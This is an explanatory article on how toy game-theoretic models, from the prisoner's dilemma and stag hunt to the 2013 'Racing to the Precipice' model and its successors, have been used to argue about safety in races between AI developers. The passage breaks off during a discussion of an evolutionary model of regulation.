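# How Toy Game-Theoretic Models Have Shaped Arguments in AI Strategy and Governance

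## What are toy game-theoretic models, and which ones appear in arguments about AI?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the other parties do. Economists, biologists and scholars of international politics have used it since the mid-twentieth century to study price wars, fights between animals and arms races. Since 2013, a small literature has applied it to artificial intelligence, mostly to the worry that companies or states competing to build a very powerful system first will do less to make it safe. That system is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, or superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks.

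Most models in this literature are toy models, a neutral term for deliberately simplified formal models that isolate one mechanism and do not try to fit data. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, define them as strongly idealised, extremely simple models of some phenomenon in the world. One of their examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents on a grid move house only when fewer than about 30 percent of their neighbours share their colour. Within a few steps the agents sort themselves into blocks of one colour, though none of them wanted a segregated city. No real city works like this, partly because income matters and people can't always move, but the result is still surprising and anyone can check it.

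### One table, four numbers

In a simple model, two AI developers, which could be companies or states, each choose whether to race (build as fast as possible and spend little on safety) or hold back (go slower and take precautions), without knowing the other's choice. The developers are the *players*. A *strategy* is a player's plan for what to do, and since these players choose only once, a strategy here is just "race" or "hold back". A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome.

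Game theorists have standard letters for the four payoffs. T, the temptation, goes to a player who races alone. R, the reward, goes to each player if both hold back, and P, the punishment, to each if both race. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who holds back alone. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the table looks like this, with A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B races |
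|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing is A's *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Mutual racing is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain a point by switching to racing.

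Any game with the order T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back, so the argument doesn't depend on mistrust, and talks and reassurances achieve nothing here unless they change the payoffs. The argument also needs only the *order* of the four payoffs, so a modeller has to know where a catastrophe ranks but not how bad it would be. That is a fairly weak assumption, but the conclusion depends on getting the ranking right.

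### Small changes, different games

If racing alone is less attractive than in the first table, perhaps because a rushed system could well be a disaster for its developer, T might fall from 4 to 2 while the other payoffs stay the same. Then R > T > P > S, and the game is a stag hunt (also called an assurance game or trust dilemma). The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can leave the hunt to catch a hare alone. Each player now does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint (3 each) and mutual racing (1 each) are both equilibria.

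Both players want the same outcome, so what could go wrong? Each has to be confident enough in the other. Let *q* be the chance, in A's estimation, that B holds back. Holding back then gives A an expected payoff of 3*q* + 0(1 − *q*), and racing gives 2*q* + 1(1 − *q*). Restraint pays when

$$3q > 1 + q, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Now make it worse to be the only one who held back, by dropping S from 0 to −3. The condition becomes 3*q* − 3(1 − *q*) > 1 + *q*, which gives *q* > 0.8. In general the threshold is

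$$q > \frac{P - S}{(R - T) + (P - S)}.$$

Both players like mutual restraint best in both cases, but in the second, each needs to be 80 percent sure that the other will show restraint before doing so makes sense. A player who has no information, and so treats the other's two choices as equally likely, would be indifferent in the first case and would race in the second.

Swapping P and S in the original numbers produces chicken, with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. Mutual racing is now the worst outcome for both players, as a head-on crash is for two drivers who each refuse to swerve. Each player's best reply is to do the opposite of the other, so the two equilibria in which nobody randomises each have one player racing and the other giving way. Holding back gives A 1 + 2*q* and racing gives 4*q*, so A does better by holding back only when *q* is below one half. A developer who convincingly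 promises restraint therefore gives the rival a reason to race, whereas in a stag hunt the same promise makes it safer for the rival to hold back too.

Two more orderings complete the set that matters for AI:

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Hold back | Race | Both hold back, or both race |
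| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Hold back | One races, one holds back |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race | Both race, and prefer it to mutual restraint |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Hold back | Hold back | Both hold back |

Racing is the dominant strategy in both a deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma, so the two are easy to confuse. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race game whose single round has T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. That round is a deadlock, because two players who both cut corners do better than two careful ones. A risk of disaster that builds up for players who cut corners can turn the whole race into a dilemma. Over a full race, two players who are always careful expect payoffs of 59 each, and two who never are expect 68(1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the highest level the risk can reach. Mutual care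 is therefore the better outcome, and the race a possible dilemma, only if *p* exceeds 9/68, or about 13 percent.

Games are easy to mislabel. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalises the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each rival's security equals its own capability minus ψ times the other side's, for any ψ above zero. Suppose racing adds one unit of capability. A side then gets 1 if it races alone, 0 if neither side races, 1 − ψ if both race, and −ψ if only its rival races. Racing is dominant for every positive ψ, but mutual racing is worse than mutual restraint only if ψ is greater than 1, meaning each side minds the other's gain more than it values its own. With ψ below 1, the formula by itself describes a deadlock, in which both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. The dilemma must then come from a harm the formula leaves out, here the danger of AI that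 does not do what its makers intended.

Arguments about AI mostly use the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses classic games to examine AI safety risks, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. In one of its scenarios, the reader is a defence minister negotiating limits on autonomous weapons, and the minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to the limits. These pairings are reasonable, but they are assumptions. A capability race is a prisoner's dilemma only if both rivals rank the outcomes in a particular order, and they may rank them differently. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states can move from a race to a stag hunt and then to harmony as losing control over superintelligence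 becomes more damaging. Under some conditions in the model, the leader pauses while the laggard races. Larger models, such as *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), replace the two choices with a continuous scale of safety.

### Playing more than once

Companies and governments often revise their plans, so a game with a single simultaneous choice models them poorly. When players expect to meet again, each can make its restraint conditional on the other's. The harshest version is the *grim trigger*, in which a player holds back until the other races once, then races forever. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and with *d* as the chance of another round, permanent restraint has an expected value of 3/(1 − *d*), while a breach gives 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is the better choice when *d* is above one third. If both players know which round is the last, they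 have nothing to lose by racing in it, which leaves nothing to lose in the round before, and so on back to the first, so both race in every round. Even without a known last round, permanent racing is also an equilibrium. Conditional restraint also requires each side to notice when the other cheats, an ability that *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) treats as one of the things cooperation depends on.

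AGI does not fit neatly into a repeated game, because its arrival could end the game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) therefore gives AGI some chance of arriving in every round, while both countries collect ordinary returns from AI until it does. If arrival in any given round is very unlikely, restraint can last if those ordinary returns are better when both sides go slowly than when both rush. As arrival becomes more likely, the threat of future punishment becomes a weaker deterrent and the prize for being first matters more. Two rivals could then cooperate for years and stop just when AGI looked close, provided the prize was large relative to the shared risk.

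### Where the games came from

The prisoner's dilemma is now famous as a prediction of what rivals will do, but it began with doubt about that prediction. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military, devised the game in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), they wanted to know whether people would settle on what is now called the Nash equilibrium, and the colleagues did not simply defect throughout. John Nash, commenting on a draft, replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single one, and he described the grim trigger strategy in passing. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners to explain the game to psychologists. Flood went on testing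 the theory against behaviour, and his *Some Experimental Games* (1958) reported six experiments and analyses on how well it applied to people playing games or bargaining.

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) applied game theory to threats, promises and bargaining between adversaries who also share an interest in avoiding disaster. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis then compared the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to study a problem that arises even between states that want only to be safe. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. In the notation of the tables above, he argued that cooperation becomes likelier when R or S rises, when T or P falls, and when each side grows more confident that the other will cooperate. He put most weight on S. A hunter who will starve without food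 today is likely to go after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions, which is the same effect as the jump from 50 to 80 percent. By contrast, states that can survive being cheated have time to wait and see what the other side does.

Some scholars of international politics thought the games were the wrong tool. According to *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, neither the stag hunt nor the prisoner's dilemma usually captures what makes cooperation between states hard, and the field needed better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority.

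### What a toy model can and cannot establish

A toy model can show that a mechanism is possible. In the first table above, two players who both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing race anyway, though neither is malicious or stupid. This is a counterexample to the claim, sometimes made, that nobody would rush to build AI if it were really dangerous. The AI Safety Book's chapter *Game Theory* uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain how AI races could persist even if every party agreed that the risk of catastrophe was high. A toy model can also show which assumptions a conclusion depends on. For example, the tables show that reassurance is useless only if T > R, so anyone assessing the claim that it is useless can ask whether T > R is true.

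The model cannot show how likely or how large the effect is. The numbers 4, 3, 1 and 0 are invented, so the "80 percent" derived from them is not an estimate about any real pair of rivals. Reutlinger and his co-authors distinguish understanding how something could possibly happen from understanding how it actually happens. Some toy models, such as a model of the Sun with a single planet, are based on a theory that observation has already confirmed, in this case Newtonian mechanics. Schelling's grid is not, and they think a model of that kind sometimes gives only the "possibly" sort of understanding. AI race models also lack a well-confirmed theory to support them. *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* questions whether a credible model world tells us even what is possible in ours, noting that toy models of markets or populations exclude factors known to affect real ones.

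The prisoner's dilemma has not done well at explaining real events. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova 2015) examines its best-known application, the political scientist Robert Axelrod's account of the informal truces between enemy trenches in the First World War. Axelrod treated the truces as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each side fired when fired upon and otherwise held its fire. Some details fit, such as the way truces collapsed once headquarters ordered frequent raids. But soldiers typically hit back about three times as hard as they had been hit, and the historian whose research Axelrod drew on estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. The game doesn't explain why there was no truce the rest of the time. Northcott and Alexandrova admit that one case isn't conclusive, though they chose it because it was arguably the strongest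 available. Their criticism defeats the claim that the game *explains* the truces, but not the more modest claim about possibility, which is the one most AI race models can support.

### How to tell whether a model influenced anyone

To readers who know the prisoner's dilemma, every argument for going faster can seem to use it, so claims that a model influenced a company or a government need to be tested. The best evidence is a text that cites or names the model. Abraham and colleagues cite Schelling, Jervis and the 2013 race model, so their report is a documented use of all three. A citation shows that an author knew a model, but not that the author would have reached a different conclusion without it. Borrowed vocabulary is weaker evidence. A speech about a "race to the bottom", in which each competitor lowers its precautions because the others do, may draw on the AI models, but the phrase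 was common in arguments about business regulation long before them.

The fact that an argument has the same structure as a game is no evidence that the game influenced it. Jervis found a British army memorandum from 1903 about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote it, reasoned that Britain would gain if only Britain built, that it would be much worse off if only Russia built, and that if both built, they would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. He concluded that Britain should build. This is the reasoning of the "race" row in the first table, 47 years before Flood and Dresher. Jervis noticed that Nicholson never considered the case in which neither side built.

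## What does the 2013 model "Racing to the Precipice" show?

The games above offer two choices, race or hold back, but real developers choose something more like an amount, such as how many months to spend on testing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, models how much safety each team would choose in a race to build the first powerful AI. It also examines how the risk of disaster would change with the number of teams, their hostility to each other and what they know.

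The project dates back to at least 2011, when Shulman and Armstrong published an abstract about states racing for AI and promised a simple model in the full paper. The risk in that model would depend on the number of competitors, the randomness in development times, how much speed a side gains by taking a given risk, and how strongly each side wants to be the first with a safe AI. The 2013 report added what the teams know as a factor, which produced its most surprising result.

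### The set-up

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Each capability is drawn independently, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely. Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

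A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 1 − *e* if a rival wins with safe AI, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable *e* is the team's *enmity*. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers that win as bad as a disaster.

Total safety always lowers a team's score by one point, and µ determines how much that point matters. If µ is 10, the strongest team can usually take full precautions and still win, but if µ is 0.1, the teams are nearly equal in skill and any of them can take the lead by skimping a little on safety. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) reused the model to study a pledge by AI firms to donate extreme profits. They interpreted µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

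In the model, a team's enmity is what it loses if a rival succeeds instead of it, divided by what it loses if there is a disaster instead. If a team would lose 10 from a rival's success and 20 from a disaster, its enmity is 0.5. If it later decides that it would lose 100 from a disaster, its enmity falls to 0.1, even though it likes its rivals no better. Any enmity below 1 therefore means that a disaster is worse for the team than a rival's success, although Roussel and colleagues present that possibility as something their own model adds.

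### When nobody knows anything

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

The teams are all in the same position, so we can look for a safety level *s* that no team wants to leave if all the others choose it. If they all choose *s*, each team wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

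The team now wins slightly more often. The trim changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε, which happens with probability ε/µ. Each extra win gives the team *s* instead of the (1 − *e*)*s* it would get from a rival's win, a gain of *es*. The total gain is therefore ε*es*/µ.

The team also wins less safely. It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its chance of success is now lower by ε, so the loss is ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

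$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{that is, when } s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety (*s* = 1) and the risk is zero.

If two teams have enmity 1 and µ is 1.5, each chooses *s* = 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent risk of disaster. A team that lowered its *s* by 0.03 would raise its chance of winning by 2 percentage points. Since a win is worth 0.75 to it, it would gain 0.015. But it already wins half the time, and each of those wins would be worth 0.03 less, so it would lose the same amount and has no reason to change *s*.

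Both teams would do better if both chose total safety. Each expects a payoff of 0.375, a half chance of winning times 0.75. With total safety, each would still win half the time and would expect 0.5. But either team could then gain by reducing its safety slightly, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with a continuous range of choices.

### When teams learn their own strength

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. A stronger team may choose a different safety level from a weaker one, so *s* becomes a function of *x*. Weighing the same gain against the same loss at each value of *x* gives

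$$e(n-1)\,s(x) = x\,\bigl(1 - s'(x)\bigr),$$

where *s*′ is the slope of the function. A straight line through zero solves it:

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{K}, \quad \text{with } K = e(n-1) + 1,$$

up to the maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the fewest precautions. A weak team rarely wins, so low safety rarely costs it anything, while a little extra speed improves its poor odds by a large proportion.

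With two teams and enmity 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The stronger team wins, and the stronger of two draws between 0 and 1.5 averages 1, so the winner's safety averages 0.5. The risk is 50 percent, double what it was when the teams knew nothing. In general it is

$$1 - \frac{n\mu}{(n+1)K} \ \text{ if } \mu < K, \qquad \frac{K^n}{(n+1)\mu^n} \ \text{ if } \mu \ge K.$$

### When everyone knows everything

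If all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by going below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth almost *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and conceding is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It prefers to overtake if

$$s - \Delta > (1-e)s, \quad \text{that is, if } s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

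The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest level of safety that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake, or total safety if its lead is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity 1, the leader takes a 70 percent risk of disaster to stay ahead. With the same lead and enmity 0.5, the risk falls to 40 percent.

The average gap between the best and second-best of *n* draws is µ/(*n* + 1). So if µ is less than *e*, the overall risk is

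$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}.$$

If µ is larger, some leads are bigger than the leader needs for total safety, and the surplus buys nothing. The risk is then higher than this expression by

$$\frac{(\mu - e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n}.$$

For two teams with enmity 1 and µ = 1.5, that adds about 2 points to 50 percent.

### Four lessons and their exceptions

With µ kept at 1.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

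| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded from their formulas that risk falls when there are fewer teams, when enmity is lower, when skill matters more than risk-taking, and when teams know less. Raising µ from 1.5 to 3, which makes skill matter more, changes the figures in the top row to 0, 15 and 30 percent.

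"Racing to the Precipice" suggested encouraging groups to merge, and reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects and trust between nations. In the paper's view, the technology largely determines how much skill matters, but funders could still favour research where cutting corners gains little. The paper called its finding about knowledge an *information hazard*, Bostrom's term for a risk that comes from people knowing something true.

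The report describes exceptions to two of its lessons. Extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With enmity 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that version, and the more teams there are, the less likely the winner is to be weak. Five teams become safer than two once µ rises above about 3.8.

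The other exception is that once teams know their own capability, learning their rivals' can reduce the risk, as it does in both rows with enmity 0.5. Teams are still safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. But under the formulas, public information is safer than private for any number of teams when µ is below *e* and *e* is below 1. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about each other is therefore too strong.

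The table also shows that most of the added risk comes from teams learning their own strength, which adds between 5 and 33 points compared with no information. Learning the rivals' strengths as well changes the risk by no more than 4 points either way. A policy of openness between rival labs would bring about that second step, and at µ = 1.5 the model gives hardly any reason to fear it. At µ = 3, with two teams and enmity 1, the same step doubles the risk from 15 to 30 percent. So the case for secrecy depends on the size of µ, and the report gives no way to measure µ in a real industry. Using a later model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, which points towards openness.

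### What the results depend on

The model caps enmity at 1, so no team considers a rival's safe success worse than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mentioned teams that hate each other enough to prefer the disaster, but left them out. Such teams would be more dangerous. With *e* = 2, balancing the gains and losses for two uninformed teams gives a risk of about 63 percent instead of 25. As Bova and colleagues pointed out, the disaster also harms everyone equally, so no team can hope that a rival will suffer most of the damage.

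No team in the model can abstain from the race. A team may choose total safety, but some team always builds the AI. The model can therefore describe how careful the teams will be, but not whether they would do better to call off the race.

In the model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. A team that is almost level with its rival can therefore gain a lot from a tiny cut in safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who later changed the model, called this guaranteed win unrealistic, along with the assumption that only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

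In the model, each unit of safety a team adds slows it by one unit. Precautions never make the AI work better or sell better, and each team knows exactly how much protection its precautions provide.

Finally, each team chooses its safety level only once. "Racing to the Precipice" describes teams lowering their safety a little at a time in response to one another, but its model calculates only where they would stop. A team in the model can't slow down if its own results alarm it partway through, and it can't make its restraint conditional on a rival's, as players in a repeated game can.

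*Racing to the Precipice* acknowledges much of this. A footnote lists possible refinements, including vaguer information, different enmities for different teams and a race that unfolds over time, but says that "the simple model is enough to gain useful insights". The report expects that what teams know will be hard to control, and warns that secrecy could damage the trust that agreements need. It concludes only that the model and its variants "may be of use" in planning and regulation. The journal version (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is slightly more careful, adding to the abstract the condition "Should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis". The caution was justified, because the 2013 report contains no data and no estimate of µ or *e* for any real competition.

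### Early readers

One early use of the model is in Tomasik's (2013) essay *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, which cited it for the claim that arms races make people willing to skimp on safety. After a friend's warning, Tomasik also worried that publicising the idea of an AI arms race might cause governments to start one. He thought the danger small, because the idea was already in popular films and governments with time to think would be more likely to cooperate.

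On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, one reader in the thread *A model of AI development* objected that cutting safety saves money but accidents ruin reputations, and asked, "Why model the first effect while ignoring the second one?" The reader suspected that the choice of parameters had fixed the outcome in advance. The complaint is partly fair, because subtracting safety from the score guarantees that competition pushes precautions down, and a penalty for a bad reputation would push them back up. But the model doesn't guarantee a dangerous race, since the risk is zero whenever uninformed teams have a µ of at least *en*. Another reader replied that organisations can manage their reputations dishonestly, as the Soviet Union did when it tried to cover up Chernobyl, in which case reputation protects the public only from shortcuts that outsiders can detect.

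The zero risk comes from the assumption that total safety is possible and lowers a team's score by only one point. If the best available precautions left a 5 percent chance of disaster, no amount of goodwill between the teams could bring the risk below 5 percent. Another commenter in the thread attributed the zero to simplification and a first-order approximation, and wanted the exact value, but the terms the approximation drops vanish as ε shrinks.

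A different comment questioned whether teams would understand their own precautions. A company might reassure its researchers that a separate group had the risk under control, with remote kill switches at the power outlets, even though such measures would not contain a true AI. The company would then believe its *s* was high when it was low, which can't happen in the model.

Another reader was reminded of a well-known model of bank runs, in which the same bank can survive or collapse depending on what its depositors expect. The AI equivalent would be a stag hunt, a race in which either every team is careful or every team rushes. "Racing to the Precipice" can't represent this, because it derives only one symmetric equilibrium for each set of parameter values.

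One reader in the thread looked forward to citing the information result whenever people complained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, was too secretive. Shulman had been a research fellow at MIRI when he contributed to the paper. The comment did not mention that "Racing to the Precipice" also includes a warning about secrecy and trust.

Bostrom gave the model a wider audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and an online reading group discussed the relevant chapter in March 2015. Bostrom describes precautions as a penalty on a team's performance, but the group's post, *Superintelligence 28*, points out that if this were their only effect, nobody would take any, even without rivals. Precautions also raise the value of winning, so competition usually reduces safety below what people would want without eliminating it.

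The same post includes a longer criticism by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who thought the model "probably too simple" to fit reality well and valued it mainly for exposing assumptions and prompting richer models. His main doubt was whether developers must sacrifice safety for speed. He suggested that customers might reward ethical companies, that many AI researchers seemed to care about safety, and that an AI designed to work closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. One participant was unconvinced and argued that effort should go to the cases where incentives work against safety, whether or not they favor it elsewhere. That may be good advice about where to work, but it doesn't show how common those cases are.

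## Do the race model's conclusions hold when its assumptions change?

Brundage valued the 2013 model partly because it might prompt richer ones, and several followed. Most keep its core trade-off between speed and safety, with disaster as a possible result, and change one or two other assumptions. Comparing them shows which of the 2013 model's lessons apply to races fairly generally and which depend on its simplifications.

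### When the strongest team can lose

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave luck a role. In their model of two states, a state's performance *k* is still its capability minus its safety level, but now

$$\Pr(\text{state 1 wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-m(k_1 - k_2)\bigr)}.$$

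The number *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if *m* is 10, and 99 percent if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

Luck makes teams more careful, because a small cut in safety adds less to their chance of winning. In the earlier example, where neither of the two teams knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 1 and µ = 1.5, the 2013 model gives a 25 percent risk of disaster. The formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues gives 17 percent at *m* = 10 and 8 percent at *m* = 5. Below about *m* = 3.7, both teams choose total safety.

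Decisiveness also affects whether openness is dangerous. When teams learn each other's strength, they compete less if they are far apart and cut safety sharply if they are level. As *m* falls and luck matters more, level teams quickly lose the incentive to skimp on safety, and their safety recovers. Teams that know only their own strength adjust much more slowly. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot (µ = 1.44, enmity 0.9), public information is more dangerous than private information above *m* = 6 and safer below it. Even in a decisive race, openness can add very little risk. With the same values, the 2013 formulas, in which *m* is infinite, give a risk of 49 percent with either public or private information.

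Part of the 2013 warning still holds, because teams that don't know even their own strength are never less safe than teams that do. But the warning about learning a *rival's* strength holds only in decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive (low *m*) in new fields and more decisive as a technology nears completion, which would make openness a good policy early on and hazardous near the end.

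They illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented the rush. Sputnik is their opposite case, in which a close rival's public success set off the space race. These cases fit the model but are a weak test of it, because nobody has measured *m* for any of them and the missile build-up was mainly about quantity and had little to do with skipped precautions.

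The race also looks worse if the losing team can cause a disaster. In the 2013 model only the winner can, but a team that eventually loses may run dangerous tests along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore give the winner's precautions a weight γ and the loser's a weight 1 − γ. If both count equally, the 25 percent risk in the example becomes 62.5 percent, even when the better performer is certain to win. The risk rises because half of the protection from a team's precautions now applies when its rival wins, an outcome that the team considers no better than a disaster at enmity 1.

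### When safer technology leads to riskier choices

Precautions that slow a team down less always reduce risk in the 2013 model, because they have the same effect as a larger µ. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found an exception by letting states choose when to deploy.

Two states advance at random through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version wins more often but is more likely to cause a disaster. At the top level, the technology is safe. A win is worth 0, a loss −*e* and a disaster −1, so *e* measures enmity on the same scale as before.

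Making the most powerful version safer can backfire. In an example with enmity 0.3, both states always deploy it if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent, but above about 20 percent they don't deploy it until they reach the top level. Research that reduces the chance from 21 to 16 percent therefore raises the overall risk, because the states start using a version they would otherwise have avoided. The draft calls this *risk compensation*. Once the states would deploy the powerful version anyway, every further improvement lowers the overall risk. Hostile states reach that point sooner, so safety research is less likely to backfire between enemies than between mild rivals.

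A long lead can also fail to protect anyone. Consider two states tied at the middle level. If both wait for the safe version, each expects to lose half the time, a payoff of −*e*/2. If one deploys the weaker version, it ends the race with some probability *h*, which includes a small chance δ of disaster. Deploying saves it *he*/2 on average and costs it δ, so it pays when

$$eh > 2\delta.$$

Below this threshold, both states wait and nothing goes wrong. Somewhat above it, the tied states take their small gamble, but a state that has fallen behind still holds back because it barely understands the only version it can build. A gap is then safer than a tie. If *eh* is higher still, the laggard gambles too, and catching up would make it less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern when δ is low, the danger of the powerful version is moderate, and progress is either slow enough or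 fast enough.

In the 2013 model with public capabilities, by contrast, a bigger lead never makes the leader less careful. The difference comes from the laggard. In the 2013 model, it can endanger the world only by winning, and the leader can always discourage it by going a little faster. Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that outsiders should help laggards catch up. They think reducing enmity may work better, and in their model more enmity never lowers the risk.

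### Does expensive computing power make a race safer?

Enmity is hard to legislate away, but governments can influence prices. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance grows with the compute spent on it, raised to the power β. The odds of avoiding a disaster grow with the compute spent on safety, raised to the power α, but they shrink as performance rises, at a rate θ. When the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes the race safer only if

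$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If compute becomes cheaper and every developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, the odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2 to the power α − θβ. With α and β both 0.5, the odds fall by 29 percent if θ is 2 and rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5. Expensive compute therefore reduces the risk of disaster only if greater capability makes systems harder to protect faster than extra safety spending can compensate. Jensen and colleagues point out that researchers know much less about how safety scales with compute than about how performance does, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

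A government could also subsidise one developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy brings the risk close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to be careful. This result assumes a prize of fixed size. A developer that valued extra capability for its own sake might use the subsidised compute to gain more of it instead of to improve safety. Smaller subsidies can increase the risk, because helping the developer that has more to lose from a disaster may push its rival to cut more corners than the careful developer can make up for. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them.

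Brundage's point about customers corresponds to a low or negative θ, where only safe systems perform well in the market. Competition can then improve safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that provides a language model and several firms that build products on it. Competition generally makes those firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its precautions. But Tsoy's examples are harms such as toxic output and misinformation, and a customer has much less reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that would strike everyone.

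### Where regulation helps and where it gets in the way

The developers in these models calculate their best choice. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead assumed that developers imitate whichever teams are doing well, as in evolutionary game theory. Teams race in pairs through a fixed number of development steps. A SAFE team incurs a cost at every step and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE team avoids the cost and moves at a speed *v* above 1, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything. Both teams earn some revenue along the way, and the first to finish takes a large prize.

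If the finish is near, the prize outweighs the other payoffs. Han and colleagues average payoffs over the length of the race, so winning the same prize sooner gives a higher payoff. In units of the prize divided by the number of steps in a safe race, two safe teams get 1/2 each, and two unsafe teams get (1 − *p*)*v*/2 each. An unsafe team racing a safe one gets (1 − *p*)*v*, and the safe one gets nothing.

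Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. But safety becomes the norm only if it is the better bet against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 0 > (1-p)v + \tfrac{(1-p)v}{2}, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}.$$

These two thresholds divide the possible races into three zones:

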